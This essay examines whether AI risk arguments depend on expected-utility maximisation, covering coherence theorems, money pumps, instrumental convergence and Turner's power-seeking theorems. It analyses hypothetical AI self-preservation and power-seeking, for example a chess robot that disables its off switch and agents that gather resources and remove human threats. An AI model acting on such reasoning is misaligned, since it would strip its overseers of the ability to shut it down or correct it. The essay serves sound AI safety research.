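# Can AI risk analysis keep the expected-utility maximiser? Revising or abandoning its assumptions

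## The expected-utility model and the risk argument built on it

Expected utility theory is a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. It describes an agent (anything that chooses among options) by how strongly the agent favours each possible outcome and how probable it thinks each outcome is. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944, and it became the standard model of rational choice in economics. In the 2000s, writers on the dangers of advanced AI used it to predict how machines more capable than people would behave. Much of the classic argument for worrying about such machines still depends on the theory.

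### Expected utility and the four axioms

A utility function assigns each outcome a number showing how strongly the agent favours it. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain holiday in Bangkok and a lottery ticket with an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam. Its utilities are 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. The ticket's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, slightly more than Bangkok's 0.75, so the agent takes the ticket. If the chance of Cardiff were 70%, it would choose Bangkok.

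The cities come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), which also explains how to derive a utility such as 0.75. The worst outcome, Amsterdam, is assigned 0 and the best, Cardiff, is assigned 1. Bangkok's utility is then the chance of Cardiff at which the agent is indifferent between the ticket and Bangkok. If that chance is three quarters, Bangkok's utility is 0.75. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. If Amsterdam were assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok's utility would be 4 and the agent would make the same choices.

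This procedure takes for granted that the agent weighs lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed what an agent's preferences must be like for that to hold. Write A ≽ B when the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B when it strictly prefers A, and A ~ B when it is indifferent. Let pA + (1 − p)B stand for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The four axioms are then:

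- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both). The agent prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing the same third option into both sides leaves their order alone.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some p for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Some odds of the best against the worst always balance the option in between.

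The theorem concerns an agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. It states that these preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when L's expected utility is at least as high. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Preferences that satisfy the axioms are called coherent. In this theorem the probabilities are given, as at a roulette wheel. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the approach to agents that must rely on their own probability estimates. He showed that preferences satisfying a longer list of axioms determine both a utility function and a set of probabilities.

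None of this shows that any real agent is coherent, and people often are not. In one version of an experiment by the economist Maurice Allais, most subjects prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the same as the first, except that a coin is tossed beforehand and one side pays nothing, so anyone who holds both preferences violates independence. Completeness is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty.

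### Computing utilities and acting as if

The theorem concerns the pattern in an agent's choices and leaves open what produces them. A chess program may store a table of values and pick the move with the highest expected score. Another agent may have no such values or calculations inside it and still choose exactly as if it did. Both agents are as-if maximisers, because an observer can describe their choices as maximising expected utility.

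Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, illustrates the difference in the Arbital article *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* with a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no option falls in between. An observer can equally well say that Robert prices a life at $510,000 or at $590,000. Robert may never have thought of such a price and may find the idea repugnant.

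The as-if reading is attractive for AI because it could apply to a neural network in which nobody can find a utility function. However, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) points out that any history of behaviour fits some coherent agent, namely one whose utility function ranks that exact history above all others. Even a robot that twitches on the floor forever maximises expected utility if its utility function ranks twitching highest. So saying that an AI will act as if it maximises expected utility does not rule out any behaviour, and predicting what it will do requires a further assumption about its utility function.

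### Choices over time

The holiday-maker chooses once. An AI system that plays a game or runs a business chooses again and again, and each choice alters the options that come later. Models of such problems, which are standard in reinforcement learning (the training of systems by trial and error), add four notions. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. A reward is a number the agent receives at each step. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which the value of a reward shrinks with each step of delay. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

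r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on.

An agent's horizon is how far into the future it considers consequences. The horizon can be a fixed cut-off, after which nothing counts, or it can be gradual, with a discount factor γ reducing the weight of later rewards. For example, an agent might have to choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 ten steps later. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth about 0.70 now, so the agent takes the immediate reward. With γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth about 1.81, so the agent waits.

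A discounted sum of rewards is one kind of utility function over whole histories, but the four axioms do not require that form. An agent could care about the overall pattern of a history in ways that no step-by-step sum captures. Engineers use reward to shape a policy during training, but the resulting policy may pursue something other than reward.

### From coherence to shutdown resistance

The risk argument has two steps. First, capable systems will avoid choices that others could exploit, so they will maximise expected utility. Second, for most goals, an agent that maximises expected utility will seek resources and resist shutdown.

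The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put the whole argument together in a lecture at Stanford in October 2007. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, drew on the theorems to argue that an agent that does not behave like an expected-utility maximiser is "vulnerable to resource loss with no benefit". The simplest case is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards. He argued that humans and animals live with such weaknesses because evolution repairs only those that some rival is exploiting at the time, whereas a machine that can inspect and rewrite its own program could look for every weakness in advance. Omohundro expected any sufficiently powerful AI to improve itself, because doing so makes all its later actions more effective, and to become more rational in the economist's sense as it did so.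 He also went further than the as-if reading by claiming that self-improving systems come to represent their goals explicitly as utility functions. This claim appears in the abstract of Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper that made the argument famous when it came out in a 2008 conference volume.

Yudkowsky's version of this step doesn't require an AI to rewrite itself. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, he argues that any strong and general pressure towards better results would have the same effect, whether it comes from training, from selection among designs or from programmers who notice that their system is wasting money. He draws a narrower conclusion, that people should expect to see no large incoherence in a highly optimised system. Perfect coherence would take too much computation for any real agent, but a flaw simple enough for people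 to predict in advance should also be easy enough for the agent or its makers to remove. Yudkowsky lists ways this could fail, including unusual designs and systems that get their power from running fixed algorithms with large amounts of computation, and he warns that no safety plan should depend on an AI becoming coherent.

AI Impacts makes a still weaker claim, that there is a pressure towards coherence whose strength is unknown and perhaps negligible. This pressure changes a system only if the system can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough from it to care, treats the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. This is much weaker than the claim that a system will maximise expected utility, and it seems to be the most that the general argument can support without further facts about a particular system.

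The next step in the argument derives behaviour from maximisation. In a 2008 talk, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a chess-playing robot because its goal sounds harmless. The robot can't win any more games once it has been switched off. Suppose it gets a utility of 1 for each game it wins and expects to win 100 more if it keeps running. There is a 5% chance that its operators will switch it off before the first game, and disabling the switch would take the time of one game. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.95 × 100 = 95, while disabling it has an expected utility of 99, so the robot disables it. This prediction doesn't require the robot to fear death or bear anyone ill will. It does depend on the utility function counting later games. If only the very next game counted, leaving the switch alone would be worth 0.95 and disabling it would be worth 0,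 so the robot would leave it alone.

More money, energy or computing power also helps with almost any goal, and a utility function that covers only chess gives no weight to the people who hold these resources now. Omohundro called tendencies such as acquiring resources "drives", meaning they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) gave this part of the argument its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that certain means would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with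 more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily want good things. An agent whose only aim was to calculate digits of pi would then have reason, in many situations, to gather resources without limit and to remove threats to itself. People could be such threats, and their bodies contain matter the agent could use.

Bostrom's case does not rest on the money-pump step, because to argue that survival is useful he needs only an agent that plans competently and has a goal that extends some way into the future. He denies that the threat of exploitation gives agents any strong general reason to correct incoherent beliefs, since an agent that expects to meet no cunning bookmaker loses little by keeping them and may save effort. A critic who refutes the money-pump step therefore removes one reason to expect dangerous maximisers, but still has to deal with competent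 planners that are not quite maximisers. Whether formal results on power-seeking also hold for these planners is a separate question.

### What the argument assumes

Five assumptions do most of the work between the model and its alarming conclusion.

- The system has complete and consistent preferences. Without them there may be no single utility function to maximise, and no guarantee that the system ranks staying on against being switched off.
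- It optimises strongly, taking the best option it can find and never stopping at one that is good enough. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Having made them, it goes on acquiring resources to check and recheck the count, because each check adds a sliver of probability and nothing else it could do is worth more.
- Its horizon is long. The chess robot that counts one game does not bother with the switch.
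- There is a single agent. Bostrom's predictions of unlimited expansion are for a system with no serious rivals, and he concedes that competition among several such systems could qualify them in ways nobody yet fully understands.
- Training has given it a fixed aim. The argument starts from an agent that already has its goal and protects it, with nothing about how a learned objective forms or whether it stays the same from one situation to the next.

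Revising the model means weakening or replacing one of these assumptions while still using preferences and optimisation to derive predictions. Abandoning it means no longer basing predictions about advanced AI on preferences and their maximisation. The online essay *Contra "Strong Coherence"* leans towards abandonment. It tentatively argues that the focus on strongly coherent systems was a mistake that set the field back, since neither humans nor other animals are strongly coherent and deep learning seems unlikely to produce systems that are.

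Any weaker model has to pass three tests. First, it must still predict something. Dropping assumptions can easily undermine this, because each one dropped allows more kinds of behaviour, and a model that allows any behaviour, as in the twitching robot example, predicts nothing. Second, it should describe real systems better than the model it replaces, which weakening an assumption does not guarantee. Third, it must be clear which risk conclusions and which safety guarantees survive the change. These need separate accounts because they often depend on the same premise. Omohundro thought designers could counteract the dangerous drives by choosing the utility function carefully, but that remedy works only if the system really maximises the function it is given. If real systems do not, both the prediction that they will resist being switched off and the plan to make them safe by specifying the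 right goal become less secure.

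## Does avoiding exploitation make an agent an expected-utility maximiser?

The first step of the risk argument is that capable systems avoid choices others could exploit, and therefore maximise expected utility. This step holds only if an agent that violates any of the four axioms is open to some avoidable loss, and a capable AI has reason to remove that weakness. Writers on AI risk have mostly relied on money pumps to show that the losses exist.

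### A pump against circular preferences

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a philosopher's defence of the axioms, illustrates the simplest case with a job offer in 1955. You hold contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. You prefer A to B and B to C, because in each case the better title costs only $500 in salary. But you prefer C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title. You therefore pay the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. You now have your original contract and $60 less, and your preferences give you no reason to refuse if the dean offers the same swaps again.

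This version works only on someone who considers one trade at a time. Suppose you know all three offers in advance. You can see that you would accept the last one, so taking B from the dean would leave you with A and less money. You prefer C to that, so you pay $20 for C and stop there, with a contract you prefer to the one you started with. This reasoning from the last choice to the first is called backward induction, and it protects you from the simple pump.

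Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to let you keep contract A and make no more offers. If you refuse, he will offer to swap A for B, and if you refuse again, to swap A for C. You would accept the last offer, so the middle offer is a choice between B and C, and you would take B. The opening offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and A less $20. You prefer A even at that price, so you pay, although you could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer. If your preferences stay cyclic after small changes in your wealth, a longer chain of offers can cost you over $1,000,000 in the same way.

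In Arbital, Yudkowsky builds a similar pump for violations of the independence axiom, using the preferences that Allais found in his experiment. A switch decides whether you hold a 10% chance of $1 million or a 9% chance of $5 million, and either prize requires the first of two ten-sided dice to show a nine. You pay a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the first die does show a nine, you now prefer the certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, so you pay another penny to move the switch back. Whatever the die shows, you would have done better to leave the switch alone. This version also fails against someone with foresight, who would expect to switch back and so have no reason to pay the first penny, but Gustafsson argues that a compelling pump for independence exists.

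The dean's offers show only that preferences should not run in a circle. The transitivity axiom also requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. An agent with no preference either way between A and C violates the axiom, but its preferences don't form a circle. Someone could try to exploit this agent by letting it pick C over A, then charging it a penny to move up to B and another to move up to A. An agent that foresees the charges would pick A at the start. The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Gustafsson's case for those three axioms therefore depends on whether there is a good pump for completeness.

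### The egg and the album

Suppose an agent can have either a Fabergé egg or a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. It may be exactly indifferent, or it may have a preferential gap. We can test for this by adding a dollar to the egg. An indifferent agent will now prefer the egg, just as an agent indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh. An agent with a preferential gap may still have no preference. A single choice can't distinguish the two cases, because an agent that has to choose will pick one of the options in either case.

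Philosophers call this reasoning the small improvement argument. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derived the conditions under which the argument and its variants reveal incompleteness, and concluded that these arguments need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice.

The standard money pump takes two trades. Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg less one dollar A−. The agent prefers A to A− but has preferential gaps between A and B and between A− and B. It starts with A. A trader offers it B for A, and then A− for B. Neither trade goes against the agent's preferences. If it accepts both, it has lost a dollar and gained nothing.

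Yudkowsky's reply to people who doubt completeness is a version of this. If an agent has no preference either way, he argues, it won't object when a trader swaps its goods in whichever direction completes the pump. But this shows only that the agent might accept both trades, not that it must. In the dean's improved scheme, your preferences require you to pay, whereas in the egg trades the agent can turn down A− without acting against any preference, and the trader then has the egg but has given up the album. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing, and agrees that it is a poor way to exploit anyone.

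Under Thornley's rule, an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down, which blocks this exploitation altogether. An agent that has given up the egg for the album will then refuse the egg less a dollar. It can keep the album because it doesn't prefer the egg less a dollar to that.

Thornley shows that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, whatever the sequence of offers, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent gives up A to reach a choice between X and Y. The rule forbids X only if X is worse than A. Obeying the rule would go against the agent's preferences only if Y were worse than X. By transitivity, Y would then also be worse than A. Both options would therefore be worse than A, and an agent with foresight would never have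 given up A to reach them.

Critics object that an agent following the rule is completing its preferences as it goes. Once it has turned down the egg, it treats the album as better than the egg less a dollar. That is true, but the resulting order depends on which offers the agent receives. If it had never been offered the egg itself, it could have picked the egg less a dollar over the album. No single utility function over these goods fits both histories, because an agent that gives up the egg for the album must value the album at least as much as the egg, and so more than the egg less a dollar. A more serious difficulty arises when offers come at random. The agent may then end up with something worse than it would have got by choosing differently, and critics conclude that it must settle its preferences beforehand. Thornley answers that bad luck can also leave an agent with complete preferences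 worse off in this way. His interest is partly practical, as he hopes developers can train agents to have preferential gaps so that they do not resist being shut down.

### Gustafsson's repair

Gustafsson rejects letting past refusals guide later choices. He relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Once the egg is gone, the fact that the agent could have kept it is a sunk cost and gives no reason to refuse the egg less a dollar. Yet accepting both trades is a mistake, and if the later trade isn't the mistake, the earlier one must be. Gustafsson concludes that an agent should never give up an option to reach a choice that could leave it with a worse version of that option and can't bring it anything it prefers to the original.

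This caution protects the agent from the two-step pump but exposes it to a longer one. Imagine that the agent has the egg and knows that a trader will make up to four offers, in this order:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg, with no further offers.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg, with no further offers.
3. Swap the egg for the album, with no further offers.
4. Swap the egg for the album less $1.

The agent could accept or refuse the last offer. Refusing the third might therefore leave it with the album less $1, and can't get it anything it prefers to the album, so the cautious agent would accept the third. At the second offer, it is then choosing between the egg less $2 and the album. If its preferential gap is wide enough to cover $2, it could choose either. Refusing the first offer might then leave it with the egg less $2, and can't get it anything it prefers to the egg less $1. The cautious agent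 therefore accepts the first offer and pays $1, although it could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

Gustafsson's pump is forcing, so it succeeds where the two-step version fails, but only if the agent distrusts itself. An agent that could count on its later self to refuse the bad deals could safely decline the first offer. Gustafsson's arguments against this sort of resolve may show that a rational person should not depend on it. But his conclusion is about what rationality requires, and the risk argument depends on a prediction about machines. A developer can easily build a machine that records what it has turned down and checks new offers against that record. If the machine does well by its own preferences and never pays a trader for nothing, calling it irrational gives no reason to expect that nobody will build it.

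### Is there a coherence theorem?

Yudkowsky begins with a money pump, in which a person pays a penny to swap pizza toppings and ends up with the original one, but on Arbital he describes the lesson as one instance of "a large family of coherence theorems". His argument needs a theorem showing that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated when some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Other writers on AI risk have repeated his claim about coherence theorems, but Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found that none of them supports it.

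| Theorem | What it establishes | What the argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy a list of axioms can be represented by expected utility | Any connection between violating the axioms and suffering a loss |
| Dutch book theorems | Degrees of belief that violate the rules of probability expose an agent to bets it is sure to lose | Any constraint on preferences |
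| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any connection with loss, and any constraint on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | An undominated policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive in the first place |

The complete class theorem comes closest, because it links dominated strategies to expected utility. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive, and its result depends on which strategies are available. For example, say you can bet $1 on heads, bet $1 on tails, or pass, and a winning bet returns $3. Neither bet dominates passing, since each loses a dollar on one side of the coin. Yet no assignment of probabilities makes passing the best choice. If heads has probability p, betting on heads is worth 3p − 1 and betting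 on tails is worth 2 − 3p, so at least one bet is always worth 50 cents or more. Passing becomes dominated only once you can also pick between the two bets at random with equal probability, which is worth 50 cents on average however the coin lands.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who is sceptical of coherence arguments, agrees with Thornley about what the theorems contain but thinks the point matters less than Thornley suggests, since any plain-English statement of a theorem leaves out some of its premises. Shah also supplies a small theorem of the missing kind. It concerns an agent that can name the price it would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If no trader can profit by leading this agent round a loop of worlds, its preferences can't be cyclic. Shah notes that the theorem assumes completeness, since the agent can price every move. Thornley replies that the theorem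 rules out only cyclic preferences, which is far from showing that the agent maximises expected utility.

The omission still seems to matter more than Shah allows. Leaving out a premise does little harm when everyone accepts it, but this premise is that advanced AI will have complete preferences, and whether that is true is a large part of what the coherence argument was supposed to settle. Thornley does not claim that future systems won't maximise expected utility, or that they will be safe if they don't. They might become maximisers for some other reason, and an agent with preferential gaps can still be dangerous.

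### The cost of being unexploitable

Another philosopher, Adam Bales, divides the argument differently, into three premises, and rejects all three. Exploitability is the claim that a series of trades can lead an agent that violates any of the four axioms to a guaranteed loss. Avoidance is the claim that advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way. Informativeness is the claim that knowing an AI acts as if it maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

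Bales is more sympathetic than Thornley to the money pump for completeness, and suspects that it works when the aim is to model how machines behave. Continuity is the axiom that lacks a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to a disaster, C, but would take B over any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Now let A− be A less a penny, and suppose the agent still prefers A− to B. By transitivity, it prefers A− to every one of those gambles. So it will pay a penny to escape a 10% risk of disaster, and the same penny to escape any smaller risk. This looks odd, but each payment removes a risk of disaster, so there is no guaranteed loss. Gustafsson concedes that his own argument for continuity is only "almost a money-pump argument".

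An advanced AI might well have preferences like these. Bales imagines one designed to promote wellbeing that counts the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. A swindler might ask such a system for £100 and promise an infinite benefit in return, but the system would first consider whether the swindler was lying and whether another use of the £100 offered a better chance of such a benefit. One response is to drop continuity. Mathematicians have models of choice without it, and even some without completeness as well, but these looser models predict less. Another response is to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption and admit that no money-pump argument supports it. The choice makes little difference to the risk argument, because an agent that gives one aim absolute priority over everything else still has reason to stay running and to gather resources for that aim.

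Whether AI systems will avoid exploitation matters more. The usual argument that they will is that developers, market pressure and AI itself push systems towards competence, which should remove exploitable weaknesses. Bales doubts that it will remove them completely. For example, company boards that decide by majority vote can have circular preferences, yet they survive in competitive markets. Many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, perhaps because a mind that represents the world in finer detail has more preferences to keep consistent.

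The benefits of being unexploitable are also smaller than they look. Bostrom's remark about the cunning bookmaker applies to preferences as well as beliefs. To run a money pump, someone has to know what the agent prefers, want to take advantage of it and control the goods to be traded. Anyone in that position usually has easier ways to exploit the agent, and these work even if it satisfies every axiom. Fraudsters lie, employers use economic power and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with.

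Making an agent more coherent takes effort and computation. The effort that goes into tidying up a system's preferences could instead go into teaching it to understand the stock market, which might protect its money better. As for computation, a description of the world that contains just 100 yes-or-no facts allows 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰, and an agent that calculated expected utilities over all of them could not finish in any useful time. An agent that merely behaves as if it had done the calculation has the same problem, since whatever produces its behaviour must still arrive at the same answers. Using a cruder description of the world or approximating can make the problem manageable, so an agent could still be a rough expected-utility maximiser, but each further degree of coherence would take more effort or computation.

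An AI with circular preferences faces a stranger problem when it designs its own successor. Suppose that, like the professor, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor coherent, it must change at least one of these preferences, for example by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI considers a change for the worse.

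Yudkowsky's position allows for a good deal of this, because he predicts only that an advanced system will look coherent to people. In one of his Arbital examples, an AI is asked how likely a hard theorem is to be true, and later how likely it is that both the theorem and a lemma that would help to prove it are true. Thinking about the lemma makes the theorem seem more plausible, so the AI gives the second question a higher probability, even though the theorem and lemma together can't be more probable than the theorem alone. An observer might notice the error afterwards, but Yudkowsky's claim rules out only large errors that people could have identified in advance. He then advises people to reason about the system as if it were coherent, and acknowledges that this is a further step. It is also the least secure step, because a system can make many errors that nobody could have predicted individually,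 and anyone who forecasts its behaviour by assuming there are none will be too confident.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes a still weaker claim, that there is only a pressure towards coherence, and adds that this pressure can act on a system's makers as well as on the system. Suppose you think $13 is too much for a red ball, but your AI pays $15 for one because it values red balls more highly on Tuesdays. Its preferences may be perfectly coherent, but you and it together have done badly, so you have a reason to change it. Grace concedes that the pressure can't be overwhelming, since people still fail Allais's test after hundreds of thousands of years. Bales reaches much the same conclusion, and adds that the pressure should be strongest in situations that a system meets often and where someone is likely to exploit its mistakes. This modest version of Avoidance survives the objections, but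 it only gives us reason to expect AI systems to be somewhat more coherent than they would otherwise have been.

### How any behaviour maximises something

Informativeness fails for a different reason, which would remain even if every advanced system satisfied every axiom. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. This agent can be maximising its utility even though it seems to be caught in a money pump. Suppose its utility function gives 1 for having a banana after the first trade, 1 for a carrot after the second and 1 for an apple after the third, with 0 for any other holding at those times, and subtracts 0.01 for each penny spent. Making all three trades then yields 3 − 0.03 = 2.97, while keeping the apple throughout yields 1 and no other course of action yields more than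 2.

In 2018 Shah gave a general recipe for this. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action. Take any policy at all and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy scores 1 at every step, the maximum possible score. (If the agent can prolong its own run, the recipe must also award nothing after the first departure from the policy. Otherwise the agent could gain by departing once to survive and collect more points later.) The robot that twitches on the floor is a maximiser by this recipe, and so is an agent that always picks the option labelled "A".

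Shah also argues that the danger can't come from the axioms. In a world without chance, where an AI could predict everything perfectly, a superintelligent machine would presumably be at least as dangerous as in ours. But that world has no lotteries to compare, so for an agent with complete preferences the axioms require little more than transitivity, meaning that if it ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C. It would be very surprising if one could deduce from this that a machine will seize power. On Shah's view, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is best understood as a compact way to describe choices. Recording an agent's choices between every pair of 100 outcomes takes 4,950 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranked list of 100 is enough. If they satisfy all four axioms, 100 numbers also cover the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, and the theorem doesn't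 limit what those numbers are.

Grace thinks this argument proves less than it seems to. It shows that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but a pressure towards coherence can still make some behaviour more likely. And finding a utility function that fits a system's behaviour doesn't show that the system is coherent, because coherence depends on what is going on inside it. AI Impacts gives the example of two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same, but the second will probably drive off eventually. Similarly, an assistant program that wastes its user's money while arranging a gym membership might conceivably enjoy talking to the gym's sales program. But if it wants the user to have both a good membership and plenty of money, and weighs the two inconsistently,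 it has a reason to change, and the change will show in its behaviour.

This is a good reply for systems that have something like internal preferences and some way to revise them. Grace accepts that the argument may not apply to a system with neither, except through its makers or competitors. Grace also calls it a guess that the revisions would tend to make a system more goal-directed, and so more dangerous.

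Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of AI alignment, offers another defence of the model. Kosoy reads the coherence argument as the conditional claim that if an agent pursues goals, expected utility is the right way to model it. Twitching robots are not a counterexample, because they don't pursue anything. Kosoy argues that agents with goals are the ones that matter, because they are the main source of danger and, if people could give them the right goals, would also be the most direct protection against dangerous systems built by others. Protecting the world would take elaborate long-term plans, and an agent that can produce such plans is almost by definition pursuing a goal.

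Shah disagrees with the last step and points to Google Maps, which plans routes without trying to acquire anything. Kosoy answers that Google Maps works only within a map that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system builds its own picture of the world and will learn from it that resources are useful. Shah's example does show that a narrow system can plan without seeking resources. The real disagreement is over whether a general system can too, and the axioms don't settle that. Kosoy agrees that, without further constraints, the claim that an agent maximises expected utility is empty.

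### Utility functions that make predictions

The model therefore makes predictions only if we limit the utility functions an AI might have, most obviously to simple ones. Shah's recipe can require a separate entry for every possible history. Even if a system received only one yes-or-no signal at each step, after 300 steps there would be 2³⁰⁰ possible histories, about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine can store an arbitrary table of that size, so real systems must follow some shorter pattern. Shah accepts that a system with an explicit utility function would usually behave as if it had goals, because its designers could write down only a fairly simple function.

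Simplicity isn't enough by itself, though. A random number generator connected to a set of motors is a very simple machine, but it only twitches. It also matters whether the utility function is about outcomes or about whole histories, which include the agent's own actions.

The fruit trades show the difference. Suppose the agent cares only about what it has at the end, and write u(apple, −3) for the utility of finishing with an apple and three pennies fewer. If each trade is an improvement, then

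u(apple, −3) > u(carrot, −2) > u(banana, −1) > u(apple, 0).

So the agent would rather have an apple and three fewer pennies than the same apple and all its money, which is a contradiction if it likes money at all. Restricting the utility function to final holdings gives the claim that an agent maximises expected utility some content, because the claim is false of this agent. We must also restrict the agent's beliefs, since an agent convinced that a carrot would bring it a fortune could have a good reason for almost any trade.

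The same restriction separates two kinds of twitching robot. One driven by random numbers will do nothing to protect itself. One that wants as many twitches as possible to happen in the world has a reason to avoid breaking down, and perhaps to gather spare parts and electricity. The two might look the same from outside for a while, but only the second behaves as the risk argument predicts, because its utility depends on a result it can bring about in many different ways.

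However, limiting utility to a single snapshot of the world would be too restrictive. As AI Impacts notes, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where they started with less money, but nobody thinks they have been swindled, because they wanted to spend time in Paris. A useful restriction has to let utility depend on what happens along the way without giving arbitrary value to each individual action. Bales, who would use expected utility as one model among several, suggests utility functions that are broad in scope, such as one that awards 1 for every game of chess won, at any place or time, with no upper limit. This function is simple and based on results, and it always leaves more utility to gain, even in the far future. Survival and resources would therefore help an agent with this function almost indefinitely.

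Whether real systems will have utility functions of this kind depends on how people build them. Defenders of the coherence argument say that a system rewarded for later results will score worse if it makes circular trades, so training should remove any tendency to make them long before the system is powerful. Developers also want products that get things done. Shah finds such arguments plausible, and has come to think it more likely than in 2018 that reinforcement learning with large neural networks will lead to powerful AI, and so that powerful systems will pursue goals. But these are reasons to expect competence at the tasks a system was trained on and in situations like those it met in training. How far into the future a system will care about results, and whether it will care about them in unfamiliar situations, depends on the training and can't be inferred from the axioms.

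## What theorems about power-seeking assume, and what survives without optimality

The second step of the risk argument is that, for most goals, an agent that maximises expected utility will gather resources and resist shutdown. Omohundro and Bostrom supported this step with examples such as the chess robot, but examples can't show that it holds for most goals. From 2019, a group led by Alexander Turner of Oregon State University set out to replace the examples with theorems. A theorem's assumptions are explicit, so we can check whether the agent has to be a perfect maximiser and what else the conclusion depends on.

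### A formula for power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a finite Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The model has finitely many states and actions, and the current state and the agent's action determine fixed probabilities for the next state. The agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives at every step it spends there. An optimal policy maximises the expected discounted total of these rewards.

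A robot is at a fork where one action switches it off and the other takes it into a corridor leading to three rooms. It stays for ever in whichever of the four end states it reaches (off, or one of the rooms) and receives that state's reward at every step. If the discount factor γ is close to 1, the single step in the corridor hardly affects the total discounted reward, so the optimal policy is to go to the end state with the highest reward.

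Now suppose we don't know the robot's reward function, and we draw a reward for each of the four end states independently from the same distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so switching off is best in a quarter of cases, as is each room. But the three rooms lie on the same side of the fork, so going that way is best in three quarters of cases.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s, their formula is

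POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V*(s, γ) is the highest expected discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes a reward that the agent gets whatever it does. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1. If we draw rewards evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, because a robot that is off has to take whatever reward that state carries. The corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. An action seeks power, compared with another action, if it leads to states with more power. Entering the corridor therefore seeks power compared with switching off.

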